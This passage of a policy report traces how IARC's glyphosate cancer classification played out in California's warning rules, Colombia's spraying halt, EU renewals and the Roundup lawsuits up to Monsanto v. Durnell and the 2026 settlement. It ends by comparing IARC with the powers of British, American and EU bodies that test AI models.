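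The injunction allowed companies to print the warning voluntarily, but EPA soon stopped them. On 7 August 2019 EPA (2019) told companies that the Proposition 65 warning was a "false and misleading statement", because the agency had found glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Under FIFRA, a pesticide with a false or misleading label is "misbranded". EPA said it would no longer approve labels with the warning, and it gave companies whose labels carried the warning solely because of glyphosate 90 days to submit new ones. OEHHA responded that EPA had mischaracterised a right-to-know law.

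The two governments later reached a compromise. OEHHA drafted a longer warning that gave both IARC's classification and the contrary conclusion of EPA and other authorities. In April, EPA (2022) wrote that it could approve this wording if companies asked for it. EPA had not changed its view of the science, but it accepted that the new text reported that view clearly enough. It has since withdrawn the letter because of the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

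### The Ninth Circuit and compelled speech

On 7 November 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that California could not require any of the glyphosate warnings it had proposed. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies say things. Courts apply a lenient test if the required statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Otherwise the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

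California offered five versions over the course of the case.

| Version | What it told the buyer | Why judges rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | "Known" has a legal meaning that shoppers would not guess |
| First alternative, 2018 | California law lists it as causing cancer | Much the same message in other words |
| Second alternative, 2018 | IARC found a cancer hazard, while EPA had tentatively found none | Suggested that the evidence was evenly balanced or pointed towards cancer |
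| Third alternative, offered at summary judgment | IARC's grades and EPA's conclusion, but still "known to cause cancer" | Kept the misleading core |
| OEHHA's wording, 2022 | IARC's finding, EPA's finding and the agreement of other authorities with EPA | Still suggested that glyphosate was unsafe |

The trial judge rejected the first four warnings. The Ninth Circuit agreed and rejected the fifth without sending it back to him. The majority considered the warnings controversial because companies disagreed with the message and most authorities supported the companies. It wrote that IARC "stands essentially alone". It said California could instead put its view on a website or run an advertising campaign.

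The objection to "known" is convincing. California calls glyphosate a "known" carcinogen only because its law relies on IARC's list, and IARC said "probably". The majority's case against the 2022 wording is weaker. The majority objected, among other things, that the text mentioned the buyer's "potential risk" although IARC had found only a hazard. But according to that same sentence, risk depends on the amount and duration of exposure, which readers need to know to avoid confusing risk with hazard.

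In dissent, Judge Mary Schroeder pointed out that all five sentences of the 2022 wording were accurate. She also objected to treating a warning as controversial because it conflicts with a company's mission, since every safety warning conflicts with the aim of selling more of the product. She thought it odd to rely on EPA when the same court had set aside EPA's finding the year before. The majority answered that EPA still held its view and planned to explain it better. It could also point to regulators in Canada, Japan, Australia and elsewhere.

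Her last worry was that manufacturers could pay for studies to create a controversy, then use that controversy to avoid a warning. The majority saw no sign that anyone had manufactured the controversy over glyphosate. Monsanto's role in the scientific literature makes that less certain, although European hazard assessors reached their conclusions from the underlying studies.

The ruling leaves the automatic link between IARC's list and cancer warnings weakest where IARC disagrees with regulators. The same court had already upheld an order blocking cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, even though EPA and IARC both regarded it as some level of carcinogen. Where everyone agrees about a chemical, a warning based on IARC's list is safe from this objection but adds little to what other agencies have already said. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling for Monsanto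 probably makes it even harder for California to require pesticide labels to carry cancer warnings that EPA has not approved.

### What California gained and lost by adopting IARC's list

The automatic link started the listing process quickly. OEHHA announced its intention to list glyphosate less than six months after IARC published the classification, whereas EPA took until December 2017 to finish its revised paper on cancer. The regulations require only 45 days between notice and listing, but glyphosate took 22 months while OEHHA answered thousands of comments and fought a lawsuit.

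The link to IARC also protected the listing from lobbying. Officials had no discretion, so neither Monsanto nor the thousands of commenters could persuade them to leave glyphosate off the list. This is valuable if a state's agencies are too close to industry, as the voters of 1986 suspected, but it also means that California cannot correct IARC. A petition to remove a chemical listed this way has to show that IARC's finding doesn't meet the listing criteria. The listing process had no place for the scientific objections, so opponents took them to court as a free speech argument.

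Another problem is that the state turned a finding about hazard into a message for shoppers. The exemption for low doses determines who has to warn, but the standard warning doesn't mention dose, so someone who reads it on a bottle of weedkiller can't tell from it whether an afternoon's use matters. In an earlier case about mobile phones, Judge Michelle Friedland compared warnings about minor risks to "crying wolf", because too many of them make people ignore all warnings.

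California's listing probably did little to change what people were exposed to. OEHHA's *Glyphosate and Proposition 65* states that the law "does not ban or restrict the use of glyphosate". Listing does ban discharging a chemical into sources of drinking water, but that ban was not at issue in the Ninth Circuit case. Otherwise the law was supposed to work by informing buyers through a warning, which the courts blocked before it took effect.

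### Colombia's spraying programme

For about two decades, Colombia had sprayed glyphosate from aircraft to destroy coca, the plant used to make cocaine. After IARC's announcement, the health ministry recommended a halt. The national drug council voted for one in May 2015, and the flights stopped that autumn. No law obliged Colombia to follow IARC, but the government treated the finding as a reason to reconsider a programme that was already controversial because the spray drifted onto homes and food crops.

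Colombia's decision reduced exposure for people under the flight paths, who had not chosen to use glyphosate and could do little to avoid it. But the government did not ban the chemical. Farmers kept using it, and in 2016 the authorities approved spraying coca from the ground. Ground spraying exposed fewer bystanders but put workers closer to the spray.

The cancer evidence may not have been the only reason Colombia halted aerial spraying. Peace talks with the FARC guerrillas had made spraying peasant farms politically awkward, and many Colombians had opposed it for years. Coca growing rose sharply after the flights ended, although it had begun to rise before then. President Iván Duque later tried to resume the flights, but the Constitutional Court had set conditions on health and consultation that his government did not meet in time.

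### Europe's two renewals

The EU had to decide whether to renew glyphosate's approval because, under EU law, a pesticide's approval lapses unless the Commission renews it. The Commission first sought a 15-year renewal, but several governments resisted, and more than a million people signed a petition that cited IARC and called for a ban. In November 2017, 18 of the 28 member states voted for a five-year renewal, just enough for the required majority.

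In 2023 EU governments voted twice on renewing glyphosate's approval, and neither supporters nor opponents had enough votes. France and Germany were among those that abstained. EU rules then allowed the Commission to decide, and it renewed the approval for ten years. The Commission relied on EFSA and ECHA, so IARC's finding influenced the politics but did not replace the EU's own scientific advice. The 2017 renewal, for five years instead of fifteen, was a political compromise, since a shorter licence does not make a carcinogen acceptable.

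The reviews still led to some restrictions. In 2016 the EU banned polyethoxylated tallowamine, the toxic surfactant, from glyphosate products after EFSA raised concerns about it. The 2023 renewal ended the spraying of crops shortly before harvest to dry them out, which can leave residues in grain. Neither restriction depended on a finding that glyphosate causes cancer. The petition also contributed to a 2019 law that makes public most of the company studies behind EU food-safety assessments. The lack of public access to such studies was one of the main reasons IARC and the regulators had read different evidence.

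### National and local bans

Several governments went further than the EU as a whole, with mixed results. Luxembourg banned glyphosate products from 2021, but its courts overturned the ban because the government had not justified it under EU law. Austria's parliament voted for a full ban in 2019, but it never took effect, and the country later restricted use by home gardeners and in places such as parks and playgrounds instead. France stopped most sales of synthetic pesticides, including glyphosate, to gardeners in 2019.

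Some local authorities stopped spraying glyphosate in places they managed. In 2019, after juries had begun to award large sums to Roundup users, Los Angeles County told its departments to stop using it. These local restrictions reduce exposure for gardeners, groundskeepers and people who use parks, but they do not affect most agricultural use. Not all restrictions on glyphosate follow from IARC's finding. Sri Lanka banned it in 2015 over fears about kidney disease and later reversed the ban.

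### The American order to produce more

On 18 February 2026, by contrast, President Trump declared domestic production of glyphosate herbicides central to economic and national security. *Executive Order 14387* (Federal Register, 2026) argues that farmers have no direct substitute and that the country has only one producer, which cannot meet demand. The order also covers elemental phosphorus, which manufacturers need to make glyphosate, semiconductors and some weapons.

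The order relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order gives the agriculture secretary power to put orders for these materials ahead of other contracts and to allocate supplies. The secretary's rules under that power must not endanger the "corporate viability" of any domestic producer.

The order mentions neither cancer nor IARC. It addresses supply and does not change EPA's duty to review the herbicide. It also invokes the Act's legal immunity, which Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026) describes as protection for producers that comply with federal directives. That immunity covers acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, so it seems unlikely to defeat claims over Roundup that Monsanto sold decades earlier.

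The order's effect on exposure is uncertain. More domestic production could keep glyphosate cheap and discourage farmers from switching to other ways of killing weeds. But if American factories only replace imports, farmers will spray about as much as before, and exposure will change mainly for people who work in or live near the mines and factories.

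## How juries and the Supreme Court treated the classification

IARC's classification did not bind any American court, but it prompted many people to sue. Bayer has faced about 200,000 claims over Roundup, according to the Associated Press count in WPXI's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*. Only a couple of dozen cases have reached a jury. Some juries awarded very large sums and others nothing. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked the plaintiffs' main argument for reasons unrelated to whether IARC was right.

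### What a plaintiff had to prove

Most plaintiffs had used Roundup for years before they developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL). They sued under state law, usually for failure to warn, which makes a manufacturer liable for not telling users of a danger. A plaintiff had to show that glyphosate can cause NHL at doses people realistically encounter (general causation), that it caused the plaintiff's own cancer (specific causation), and that Monsanto gave no warning of a danger it knew or should have known about. In a civil trial, the jury has to find each of these more likely than not.

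A panel of federal judges sent all the federal cases to one judge, Vince Chhabria of San Francisco, to prepare them for trial. By July 2018 he had more than 400. He first took up general causation, the question of whether glyphosate can cause NHL, because every case would fail unless the plaintiffs had at least one reliable expert opinion that it can. Under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, federal judges must exclude expert testimony that does not rest on reliable methods. Monsanto asked Chhabria to exclude the plaintiffs' experts, which would have ended the federal litigation.

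### Why the IARC finding was not enough

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on general causation on 10 July 2018 in *In re Roundup Prods. Liab. Litig.* (2018). He called it a "very close question" and saw two problems with the plaintiffs' case.

One was that they relied heavily on IARC, which had assessed only the hazard. Chhabria added that IARC's "probably" does not translate into "more likely than not". If $r(d)$ is again the extra probability of cancer at dose $d$, IARC and the court were asking about different things:

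$$\text{IARC: } r(d) > 0 \text{ for some } d \qquad\qquad \text{Court: } P\big(r(d) > 0 \text{ for some realistic } d\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Chhabria wrote that a substance can justify precautions and more research even when the evidence of its danger is too weak for a jury to find for a plaintiff.

The gap between hazard and risk is narrower for glyphosate than the standard definitions suggest, because IARC's experts had reviewed studies of farmers who sprayed at ordinary working doses. But they graded that evidence only "limited", so IARC's finding was weakest on whether glyphosate causes cancer in people at those doses, which was the question that mattered most in court.

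The other problem was the human evidence, which Chhabria found "rather weak". He thought the evidence as a whole was too equivocal to support any firm conclusion, so he doubted experts who were confident that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

He let the cases continue anyway. He had to decide only whether a jury could hear the experts, not whether they were right, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeal court above him, had told trial judges not to exclude an opinion merely because it seemed shaky. He admitted three experts: Christopher Portier, the epidemiologist Beate Ritz and the pathologist Dennis Weisenburger. All three had gone beyond IARC's analysis and concluded for themselves, from the evidence as a whole, that glyphosate causes NHL in some people exposed to it.

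HarrisMartin's *Roundup MDL Court Rejects Daubert Challenges to General Causation* reports that Chhabria also warned of a "significant possibility" that he would exclude experts who went no further than IARC. He later applied much the same test in *Engilis, Jr. et al v. Monsanto Company* (2023), where he faulted two experts for not offering independent opinions on general causation. In *Pretrial Order No. 293*, he excluded Luoping Zhang, the lead author of the meta-analysis that found a 41% increase in risk, and gave judgment for Monsanto. An IARC classification or a published study could support an expert's opinion, but the judge could still exclude the testimony.

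### From "can cause" to "caused"

IARC's finding is about a substance, so it gives no direct help with specific causation. Studies of groups can help a little. If people who spray have a relative risk $RR$, and glyphosate causes the whole difference, the chance that it caused a given sprayer's lymphoma is roughly:

$$P(\text{caused by glyphosate}) = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

This share is above one half only if $RR$ is above 2. The meta-analysis figure of 1.41 gives 29%, as calculated earlier. The North American pooled estimate for men who handled glyphosate on more than two days a year, 1.73, gives 42%. The older Canadian estimate for the same level of use, 2.1, gives just over half, but that study had not fully separated the effect of glyphosate from that of other pesticides. On most of the better estimates, a typical heavy user could not meet the civil standard with statistics alone.

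Courts do not apply this formula mechanically, and it misses cancers that would have developed anyway but that glyphosate caused to appear sooner. The plaintiffs' doctors usually listed the possible causes of a patient's lymphoma and ruled out those that did not fit, taking account of how much the patient had sprayed. This method works well for diseases with a few known causes but less well for NHL, because doctors cannot find a cause in most patients. Even after they rule out the other known causes, the cause could be unknown rather than glyphosate.

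The classification was more useful to plaintiffs in arguing failure to warn. After March 2015, Monsanto could hardly claim not to have been told of a possible link with cancer. But many plaintiffs had stopped spraying by then, and a finding from 2015 does not show what a company should have known in 2005. Their lawyers relied instead on case-control studies published since 2001, which IARC had also used, and on Monsanto's internal documents.

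### Johnson, Hardeman and Pilliod

Dewayne Johnson, a California school groundskeeper with a T-cell lymphoma of the skin, had sprayed a Monsanto glyphosate herbicide at work. In August 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million in the first verdict of the litigation. The NIEHS reviewers later rated the evidence on T-cell lymphomas "inconclusive".

Edwin Hardeman had used Roundup on his land north of San Francisco for more than two decades, until 2012. Chhabria split his trial, the first in federal court, in two so that jurors would decide whether Roundup had caused his cancer before they heard most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct. In *Hardeman Pretrial Order Bifurcation* (2019), Chhabria expected that jurors would need limited information about the IARC classification in the first stage, with an instruction about its limited usefulness. He also thought he might admit evidence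 that Monsanto had manipulated study results, but not evidence that it had tried to influence agencies or public opinion.

At Hardeman's trial, the judge let the jurors hear about IARC's finding and three regulators' rejections of it, but excluded the views of other regulators. The Ninth Circuit later upheld that choice. Hardeman had also had hepatitis C, another possible cause of NHL. According to the court's *Hardeman Pretrial Order* (2019), the jurors had to decide whether he had proved that his exposure to Roundup was sufficient to cause his cancer. They decided that he had, and then awarded $80 million.

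That first-stage verdict counts against the theory that juries found causation only because they were angry at Monsanto. It adds little to the scientific evidence, since the jurors heard about the same studies Chhabria had found weak.

Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a married couple, both developed NHL after using Roundup around their homes for about 30 years. In May 2019 a jury in Oakland awarded them more than $2 billion, nearly all of it punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to compensation.

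| Case | Compensation, by the jury | Punitive damages, by the jury | Jury's total | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | $39 million | $250 million | $289 million | $20.5 million |
| Hardeman | $5.3 million | $75 million | $80 million | $25.3 million |
| Pilliod | $55 million | $2 billion | $2.06 billion | $86.7 million |

Judges cut all three awards, mainly by reducing the punitive damages. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and the Pilliods' punitive damages were 36 times their compensation. In Johnson's case, the trial judge reduced the total to $78.5 million. An appeal court then cut his compensation too, because California law did not let him recover for the years of life he stood to lose. Together the three juries awarded about $2.4 billion, and the plaintiffs kept about 5% of it. No judge reduced an award because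 of doubts about whether Roundup had caused the cancers.

Monsanto then began to win trials. In October 2021 a Los Angeles jury found that Roundup was not a substantial cause of a boy's lymphoma, and that December another California jury rejected a woman's claim. The company won nine trials in a row before losing several in late 2023. In one of those cases, a Missouri jury awarded $1.56 billion, which the judge cut to $611 million. A Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion in 2025.

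Juries heard much of the same science and disagreed about as sharply as the official agencies had, partly because the plaintiffs had different cancers and different histories of glyphosate use. With so few trials and such large awards, one verdict against the manufacturer could outweigh a long run of wins.

### Why Bayer settled

In June 2020 Bayer announced settlements worth $10.1 to $10.9 billion. According to Bergeson & Campbell, the company had considered fighting on but expected more advertising by lawyers, more plaintiffs and more than twenty trials a year with uncertain results. Bayer judged that losing in court would probably cost much more than settling.

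The arithmetic supports that judgement. The agreements covered more than 100,000 claims, at an average of less than $110,000 each. Hardeman's final award of $25.3 million would have settled about 230 claims at that price. If every case had gone to trial with $25.3 million at stake, settling would have been cheaper even if Monsanto expected to win 99% of them. The comparison is crude, because courts could try only a few cases a year and most awards would probably have been smaller. But it shows why a company might pay billions to settle claims even if it expects to win most of them at trial.

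The agreements did not cover everyone who had used Roundup and might fall ill later. In 2021, Chhabria refused to approve a separate $2 billion deal for these people because he thought it would do far more for Monsanto than for users who were not yet ill.

Courthouse News' *Roundup settlement of up to $45 million wins final approval* reports that Bayer also promised to take glyphosate out of the weedkillers it sold to American gardeners. Bayer maintained that glyphosate was safe and made the promise to prevent further lawsuits. It has since removed glyphosate from new versions of Roundup for home use, which EPA had never required it to do.

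The same article describes a settlement for people who did not claim to be ill but argued that they had paid too much for Roundup because the label carried no cancer warning. Buyers filed up to about 230,000 valid claims, worth $12 to $14 million, and could receive between 50 cents and $33 a bottle.

### The label and federal law

Monsanto also argued preemption, the constitutional principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. This argument did not depend on the science. FIFRA lets states restrict or ban a pesticide, but it forbids them to impose "any requirements for labeling or packaging in addition to or different from those required" by the act itself. Monsanto argued that a jury imposed such a requirement when it punished the company for leaving out a cancer warning.

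The plaintiffs replied that FIFRA itself prohibits "misbranding", which includes selling a pesticide whose label lacks a warning necessary to protect health. They argued that if Missouri law and FIFRA both require adequate warnings, Missouri law adds no requirement to the federal one.

Federal appeals courts split over whether FIFRA bars failure-to-warn claims. The Ninth Circuit let Hardeman's claims stand in 2021, and the Eleventh Circuit, in Atlanta, let a similar claim proceed in *Carson v. Monsanto* in 2024. Later that year the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, ruled for Monsanto in *Schaffner v. Monsanto*. The Biden administration thought that FIFRA did not bar the claims, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Monsanto's appeal against Hardeman in 2022. The Trump administration reversed the government's position and urged the Court to take up the issue. In January 2026 the Court agreed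 to hear *Monsanto v. Durnell*.

### The majority in *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years. He sued in Missouri in 2019, and in 2023 a jury found for him on failure to warn and awarded $1.25 million. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a majority that included both conservatives and liberals. His argument has four steps:

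1. A duty to warn under state law is a state labelling requirement, even if a jury enforces it by awarding damages.
2. The label that EPA approves is a federal labelling requirement.
3. Durnell's claim would require Monsanto to add a cancer warning, which the approved label does not contain.
4. FIFRA forbids states to add to federal labelling requirements or depart from them, so it bars the claim.

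According to the law firm Dechert (2026), both sides accepted that state tort duties count as labelling requirements. They disagreed mainly about the status of EPA's approval.

The majority reasoned that before EPA registers a pesticide, it must decide whether the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. Once EPA approves the label, the manufacturer must use it and cannot change it without the agency's permission. A manufacturer that uses a different label can face civil and criminal penalties. EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer and had approved labels without a cancer warning, so in the majority's view federal law required Monsanto to sell Roundup without one.

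Kavanaugh relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case in which the Court held that federal approval of a medical device bars state-law claims that would impose different safety requirements. The preemption clause in the device law is worded almost the same as FIFRA's, and the majority saw no reason to treat pesticide labels differently.

*SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) sets out Durnell's four main replies and the majority's answers. The chief reply was that Missouri law and FIFRA require the same thing, an adequate warning. The majority thought this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality". Two building codes may both require safe stairs, but if one inspector has approved a staircase without a handrail and another insists on adding one, the builder faces two different demands.

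He also argued that EPA had no authority to make its approval of a label binding. The majority answered that FIFRA expressly directs the agency to decide whether labels comply and to issue regulations.

His third reply relied on a sentence in FIFRA under which registration is not a defence to an offence under the Act. He argued that if registration cannot protect a company that breaks federal law, it should not protect one from a state claim either. The majority read the sentence as covering only federal enforcement. It added that Monsanto was relying on EPA's specific decision about cancer warnings, not on the mere fact of registration.

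Finally, Durnell argued that EPA may take years to react to new evidence and that lawsuits can protect people in the meantime. Kavanaugh pointed to manufacturers' duty to report new safety information, EPA's own monitoring and the right to challenge the agency in court. Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who think EPA has overlooked something are "free to petition EPA to modify, suspend, or cancel a pesticide's registration".

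That answer is weaker for glyphosate than for most pesticides. Critics had already won in the Ninth Circuit in 2022, and four years later EPA had not replaced the finding that the court set aside. A successful petition could also change only future labels and would not compensate someone who was already ill.

### How the majority distinguished *Bates v. Dow*

The main obstacle for the majority was the Court's own decision in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). Texas peanut farmers said a Dow weedkiller had damaged their crops, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grew. The Court held that FIFRA does not bar a state claim that requires the same thing as the statute's own ban on misbranding. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the farmers' claims met that test.

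The National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) explains how the majority distinguished *Durnell* from *Bates*. The claim in *Bates* was about whether the product worked as the label promised, which EPA had not reviewed, while Durnell's was about safety, which EPA reviews closely before approving a label. On this reading, *Bates* still allows claims about matters that EPA has not examined, but a claim that the label needs another safety warning fails if EPA has approved the label without it.

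### Justice Jackson's dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal, dissented, and the conservative Justice Neil Gorsuch joined her. William Boyd, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggests in Legal Planet's *The Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Bayer* (2026) that Gorsuch's strong commitment to states' powers explains his vote.

Jackson agreed that states may not add to federal labelling requirements, but she thought the majority had picked the wrong requirement. In her view, the federal requirement is FIFRA's ban on misbranding, which continues to apply after EPA approves a label. Approval is only the agency's judgement that the label complies, and that judgement may be wrong or become outdated as new evidence emerges. If the label lacks a necessary warning, the product is misbranded under federal law even if EPA approved the label, and a state claim based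 on the same defect adds nothing to the federal requirement.

Suppose EPA approves a label in 2010, strong evidence of a new danger appears in 2015, and EPA orders a warning in 2020. Under Jackson's reading, a label without the warning may break federal law from 2015, and someone who falls ill in 2017 can sue under state law for the same failure. Under the majority's reading, the old label remains the federal requirement until EPA changes it, so that person's claim fails.

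Jackson drew support from the sentence Durnell had used, under which registration is no defence to an offence under FIFRA. If an approved label always satisfied the law, a registered product sold with that label could never be misbranded, and Congress would have had little reason to write the sentence. The same provision makes registration "prima facie evidence" that a label complies, and others can rebut such evidence.

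She also cited *Bates* against the majority. If EPA's approval of a label were enough to bar state claims, the Court would have had no reason in 2005 to ask a lower court whether the farmers' claims matched the misbranding standard. The majority's distinction between safety and effectiveness answers part of this objection but doesn't fully explain why *Bates* made the misbranding standard the test.

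Monsanto had argued separately that it could not obey both state and federal law, a question the majority did not need to decide. Jackson replied that a manufacturer "can easily comply with both federal and state law by stopping sales" (quoted in Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026, *Supreme Court*). She also thought federal law allowed Monsanto to add a cancer warning without asking EPA first, but this is hard to reconcile with EPA's 2019 announcement that it would not approve California's cancer warning on glyphosate labels.

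Both readings of the statute are reasonable. The majority's reading fits a manufacturer's practical position, since it risks penalties if it changes an approved label on its own. Jackson's gives more meaning to the sentence on registration and works better when the agency reacts slowly. Boyd calls her reading "plausible" and more protective of health. In *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Cardozo law professor Michael Herz describes the disagreement as narrow and technical. He calls the view that an approved label is not a binding requirement "plausible but not necessary", and thinks Monsanto was bound to win once the Court rejected it.

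Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether FIFRA is constitutional. He doubted, among other things, that an agency's decision can override state law. No other justice signed his opinion.

### What the Court left undecided

The Supreme Court decided who determines what a pesticide label must contain, not whether glyphosate causes cancer or whether EPA had judged the evidence correctly. IARC's finding therefore became almost irrelevant to claims about the label. Even if IARC moved glyphosate to Group 1, a plaintiff with Durnell's claim would still lose. If EPA ordered a cancer warning, new labels would carry it, but the majority's reasoning would probably still protect Monsanto from claims about the years when the approved label had none.

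Other kinds of claim may survive the ruling. Targ and colleagues list claims over manufacturing defects, broken express promises and fraud unconnected to the label. States can still restrict the sale or use of a pesticide. The Straits Times reports that plaintiffs' lawyers say the ruling still allows claims of defective design and negligence, while Bayer argues that it bars these too.

Lawyers also disagree about how far the decision reaches beyond pesticides. Dechert expects it to help makers of non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because the majority mentioned similar clauses in the laws on those products. Herz reads it as a decision about one provision of one statute. The majority's comparison supports Dechert where a law's wording and approval process are like those in the pesticide law, but the ruling does not mean that federal approval of a product always bars lawsuits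 over it.

### The Aretino trial

The remaining claims first went to trial in St Louis. Theresa Aretino, Cynthia Fernandez and Betty Larkin had sued in 2020, saying that they developed NHL after using Roundup regularly. Fernandez died before the trial began. With failure to warn excluded, their lawyers argued that Roundup was defectively designed and unreasonably dangerous, and that Monsanto had been negligent in selling it and had committed fraud.

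On 29 October 2026 the jury unanimously found for Monsanto on every claim. Bayer said the verdict showed how hard it would be for other plaintiffs to win. The result is encouraging for the company, but one verdict does not establish that design or negligence claims will usually fail. Monsanto had also won many trials when plaintiffs could still bring failure-to-warn claims.

### The $7.25 billion settlement

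Bayer had proposed a new settlement on 17 February 2026, a month after the Supreme Court agreed to hear Durnell's case. Settling before the ruling protected both sides from an unfavourable decision. Bayer would have faced tens of thousands of claims with no federal defence if Durnell had won, and most plaintiffs stood to lose their best argument if he lost, as he did.

Missouri judge Timothy Boyer gave the deal final approval on 20 November. Monsanto will make capped annual payments for up to 21 years, totaling at most $7.25 billion. dpa-AFX's *Court Approves Roundup Settlement As Bayers Advances Strategy To Contain Litigation* (2026) reports that the deal covers people exposed to Roundup before 17 February 2026 who already have NHL or are diagnosed within 16 years after the deal takes effect. Bayer admits no wrongdoing.

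Payments depend on how people used Roundup, how severe their cancer is and how old they were at diagnosis. Farm, industrial and turf workers who had long exposure and were diagnosed with an aggressive cancer before age 60 would receive $165,000 on average. People diagnosed at 78 or older would receive an average of $10,000. The lawyers' fees come to $600 million.

Members of the class could opt out and go to trial, but Monsanto could cancel the deal if too many did, as Bloomberg Government's *Bayer Eyes Deal to Pay More Than $7 Billion in Roundup Cases* reported in February. After the Supreme Court ruled, some people who had opted out asked to rejoin. The court handling the settlement moved the final hearing to September to allow time to process their requests, according to Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation* (2026).

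Their change of mind makes sense. A payment of $165,000 is about 13% of what Durnell's jury awarded him, so a top-tier claimant who expected an award of that size would need a better than 13% chance of winning to prefer a trial, even before legal costs and years of delay. The deal is much less attractive to older patients offered $10,000, who would need less than a 1% chance, if they can find a lawyer willing to take their case to court.

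Several plaintiffs' lawyers fought the settlement, including Ashley Keller, who had argued Durnell's case at the Supreme Court. The New Lede's *Battle over $7.25 bln Roundup settlement takes a new turn* reports that the objectors called it a sweetheart deal that paid its lawyers well and patients little while Bayer went on selling glyphosate without a cancer warning. Another lawyer, Gerson Smoger, complained that it would bind future patients for decades and leave them no chance of punitive damages. His is the most serious objection, because people who are still healthy have little reason to read a settlement notice about a cancer they may never get.

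Supporters replied that thousands of patients might otherwise wait indefinitely and receive nothing. Boyer found the payments "fair and adequate" and thought Bayer might have sought bankruptcy protection for the business if he had rejected the deal. In Iowa Public Radio's *A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement*, Bill Billings, a class member from Iowa who developed an aggressive lymphoma after using Roundup on his lawn for two decades, said he did not see the settlement as a win for people with the disease.

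The objectors had already tried to move the settlement to federal court. A federal judge sent it back to St Louis in June, and an appeal court dismissed their challenge in August. They can still appeal against Boyer's approval, and Bayer says any appeal would suspend further payments until it ends.

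## How far the case applies to AI testing institutes

IARC could not control how others used its glyphosate finding. A California statute, plaintiffs' lawyers and a few governments gave the finding practical effect, much of which regulators and courts later removed. Government institutes that test AI models also depend on others to act on their findings. No author named below compares these institutes with IARC, so the parallels and differences are this report's own argument from the two records, not an established result.

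### What the British and American institutes may do

Britain founded its institute in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could respond well to AI only if they understood it better. It added that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

The body, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and informs British and allied policymakers. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it claims no power to license, delay or withdraw a model. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and that developers would still decide what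 to release. The institute usually needs developers' consent even to test their models. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by the institute, describes its work with the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

The Biden administration announced the American counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads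 unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, whereas IARC has no comparable duty to look after an industry.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a second, classified process for assessing cyber capabilities. A letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) names the officials in charge as the treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Developers can choose to give the government early access to their most capable models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order authorises no mandatory licence, clearance or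 permit. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a government-managed review window before release.

### Who can restrict a model

Unlike either institute, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents and require access to a model so that it, or outside experts it appoints, can evaluate the model. Where necessary, it can call on the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if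 training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The Commission decided on glyphosate using evidence that EFSA and ECHA had assessed. It can both assess AI models and act on the results itself, although a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission is therefore more likely to respond to a worrying finding, but a company that disputes the finding faces the same institution as assessor and enforcer.

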